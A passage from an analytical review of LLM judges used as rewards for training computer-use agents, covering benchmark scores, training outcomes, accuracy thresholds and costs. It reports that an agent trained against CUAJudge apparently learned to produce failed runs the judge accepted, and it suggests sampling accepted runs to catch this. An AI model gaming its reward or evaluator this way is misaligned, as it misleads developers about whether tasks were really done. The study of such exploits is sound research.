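When both judges use the same form of reward, SeekJudge's lead over CUAJudge shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.5, which is less than the standard error of 2.8 for a single group of tasks. Most of SeekJudge's advantage here may therefore come from its richer reward, although these differences are noisy too.

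Unlike the other judges, SeekJudge was also adjusted using the checkers' labels. Before training, Wan and colleagues fitted the formula that combines its scores to about 1,000 labelled runs by the untrained agents. When they instead fitted the formula only to benchmark data, test success on Impress was 36.5% rather than 38.8%, still six points higher than with the checkers' reward. The adjustment therefore explains only part of SeekJudge's lead in the one case they tested.

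#### How the verdicts changed during training

The most informative result may come from Qwen3-VL's training, during which Wan and colleagues recorded both the judge's and the checkers' verdicts on every run. The table shows how much each acceptance rate changed, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Judge used as reward | Rise in the judge's acceptance rate | Rise in the checkers' acceptance rate | Judge minus checkers, start | Judge minus checkers, end |
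|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge's acceptance rate rose by 30 points, but the checkers confirmed only 5 of them. At the start of training, CUAJudge accepted fewer runs than the checkers did, and on CUAStepBench it had rejected about three-quarters or more of the failures. A developer who had tested it on the untrained agent's runs would have had little reason to worry that it would accept failed runs. After 75 training steps, it accepted far more runs than the checkers did.

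Some of those runs may be successes that the checkers missed. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 14% of the OSWorld runs that the checkers had marked as failures were successes. At that rate, checker errors could not explain all of the final 17.7-point difference. The agent probably learned to produce failures that CUAJudge accepts.

The agent seems to have exploited OS-Themis very little, since the judge's verdicts moved away from the checkers' by only 2.9 points, but the agent didn't learn much either. OS-Themis missed about half of the successes on CUAStepBench, and missing so many gives an agent less to learn from. For Qwen3-VL, the two judges led to almost the same test success for different reasons, which can be seen only from the record of both sets of verdicts.

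Anyone training with a judge can run a similar test without a checker for every task. They could regularly have people label a small sample of the runs the judge accepted, and stop training if the share of false successes rises.

### Step scores added to the checkers' reward

In October 2026, Shang and colleagues published a second comparison between benchmark scores and training results. Their judge groups actions by subgoal and scores every step of a run. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc, and kept the checkers' verdict as the main reward. Each step's advantage was the usual one for the run's outcome plus half of an advantage calculated from the judge's step scores. The experiment therefore tests the judge only as an addition to a checker, not as a replacement.

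| Training reward | Step F1 on CUAStepBench | Success rate, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 22.6% |
| Checkers only | – | 30.4% |
| Checkers and SeekJudge's step scores | 38.1% or 36.3%, depending on the model | 31.4% |
| Checkers and Shang and colleagues' step scores | 39.9% | 34.5% |

The judge with the higher benchmark score again trained the better agent. With two judges, that would happen half the time by chance. As before, the team that ran the comparison had also developed the winning judge.

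F1 may understate the difference between the two judges. Shang and colleagues' judge catches 57% of the wrong steps, and its precision implies that it wrongly flags about 13% of the correct ones. SeekJudge-9B catches 33% and wrongly flags about 4%. The reward gap between correct and wrong steps would then be about 0.45 for the first judge and 0.29 for the second. This difference seems to explain a three-point difference in training better than a lead of less than two points in F1 does. However, both methods use graded scores in training, so a gap calculated from yes-or-no labels is only a rough guide.

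Shang and colleagues also report single-run results that are several points higher, including a 40.6% success rate for their method. Every single-run figure exceeds the corresponding three-run mean, which would be very unlikely if they had picked the runs at random, so the means are safer to use. The tests may also have included training tasks. Most of the single-run Chrome results fit a set of 46 tasks, which is the total number of Chrome training and test tasks in Wan and colleagues' work. If so, the results show how well the agents learned those tasks and are weaker evidence of how they would perform on new ones.

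The value of step scores seems to depend on how training uses them. Adding SeekJudge's average step score to the reward for the whole run helped UI-TARS on Impress. But when Wan and colleagues credited each step with its own score, average test success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen3-VL. Shang and colleagues also credited steps individually, and SeekJudge's scores improved on the checkers' reward by only one point.

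### The 90% bar

Sun and colleagues call about 90% accuracy "a common working bar" for a reward model and conclude that only the most expensive judges come close to it. They cite no source for the figure where they introduce it. Under the theory of random errors, any positive reward gap allows some learning and a larger gap allows faster learning, so the theory gives no reason to set the bar at 90%.

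The training results don't support a strict threshold either. SeekJudge-9B's accuracy was about 87% on AgentRewardBench and 70% on the harder CUAStepBench, yet agents trained with it did about as well as those trained with the checkers. Checkers can also fall below such a threshold, as WebArena's agreed with experts on only 77% of the AgentRewardBench test runs. Even a highly accurate judge may spoil the training if it has one fault that an agent can exploit.

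When most runs fail, 90% agreement with experts can be weak evidence that a judge is good. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared two judges for training agents on 500 runs by Qwen3-VL-Plus, with expert annotators double-checking the verdicts. It based its reward model on WebJudge, which agreed with the experts on 90.0% of the runs and had an F1 of 77.4%. These figures imply that WebJudge made 50 errors and correctly accepted about 86 successful runs, so between 17% and 27% of all runs succeeded. A judge that rejected every run would therefore have had an accuracy of 73% to 83%.

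If all 50 errors were wrongful acceptances, WebJudge's reward gap would be 0.88, and about 37% of the runs it accepted would be failures. If they were all wrongful rejections, the gap would be 0.63, and every accepted run would be a real success. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but an agent trained on the rewards would learn quite different things.

### The cost of judging during training

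The 51,200 verdicts in Sun and colleagues' cost estimate come from 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task. At prices from May 2026, they would cost:

| Judge | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $4,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | about $2,300 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | about $68 |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too low. Sun and colleagues also say that judging all 1,019 *OSReward* runs with it costs about $100, and at that rate 51,200 verdicts would cost about $5,000. The estimates for the other two judges agree with their costs on the full set. All three estimates assume runs as long on average as those in *OSReward*, so training on longer tasks would cost more.

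A developer can partly make up for a cheaper judge's smaller reward gap by running the agent more times. If errors were random and half the agent's runs succeeded, OS-Shepherd-9B would need about 1.2 times as many runs as Claude Opus 4.8 to give an equally clear signal, or about 2.7 times as many on runs like those in OSReward-Hard. The extra verdicts would cost very little, but each extra run also takes computing time for the agent and its environment. More runs would not correct a judging error that the agent has learned to exploit, and could reinforce the exploit.

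Judging also takes time. When Wan and colleagues waited until the end of each run to judge it, a round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, of which 18.3 were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. They cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds and the whole round to 48.8 by starting, during the run, the parts of SeekJudge that don't depend on later actions.

These costs are a serious obstacle to using the strongest judges routinely, but not to testing them. One of Wan and colleagues' training runs needed 4,800 verdicts and about a day on eight A100 GPUs. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the reward for both agents on all three groups of tasks would take 28,800 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 to $2,800 at the prices above. An independent team could repeat these runs with several judges from different parts of the *OSReward* ranking, all giving the same kind of reward, to see whether higher-ranked judges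 train better agents.
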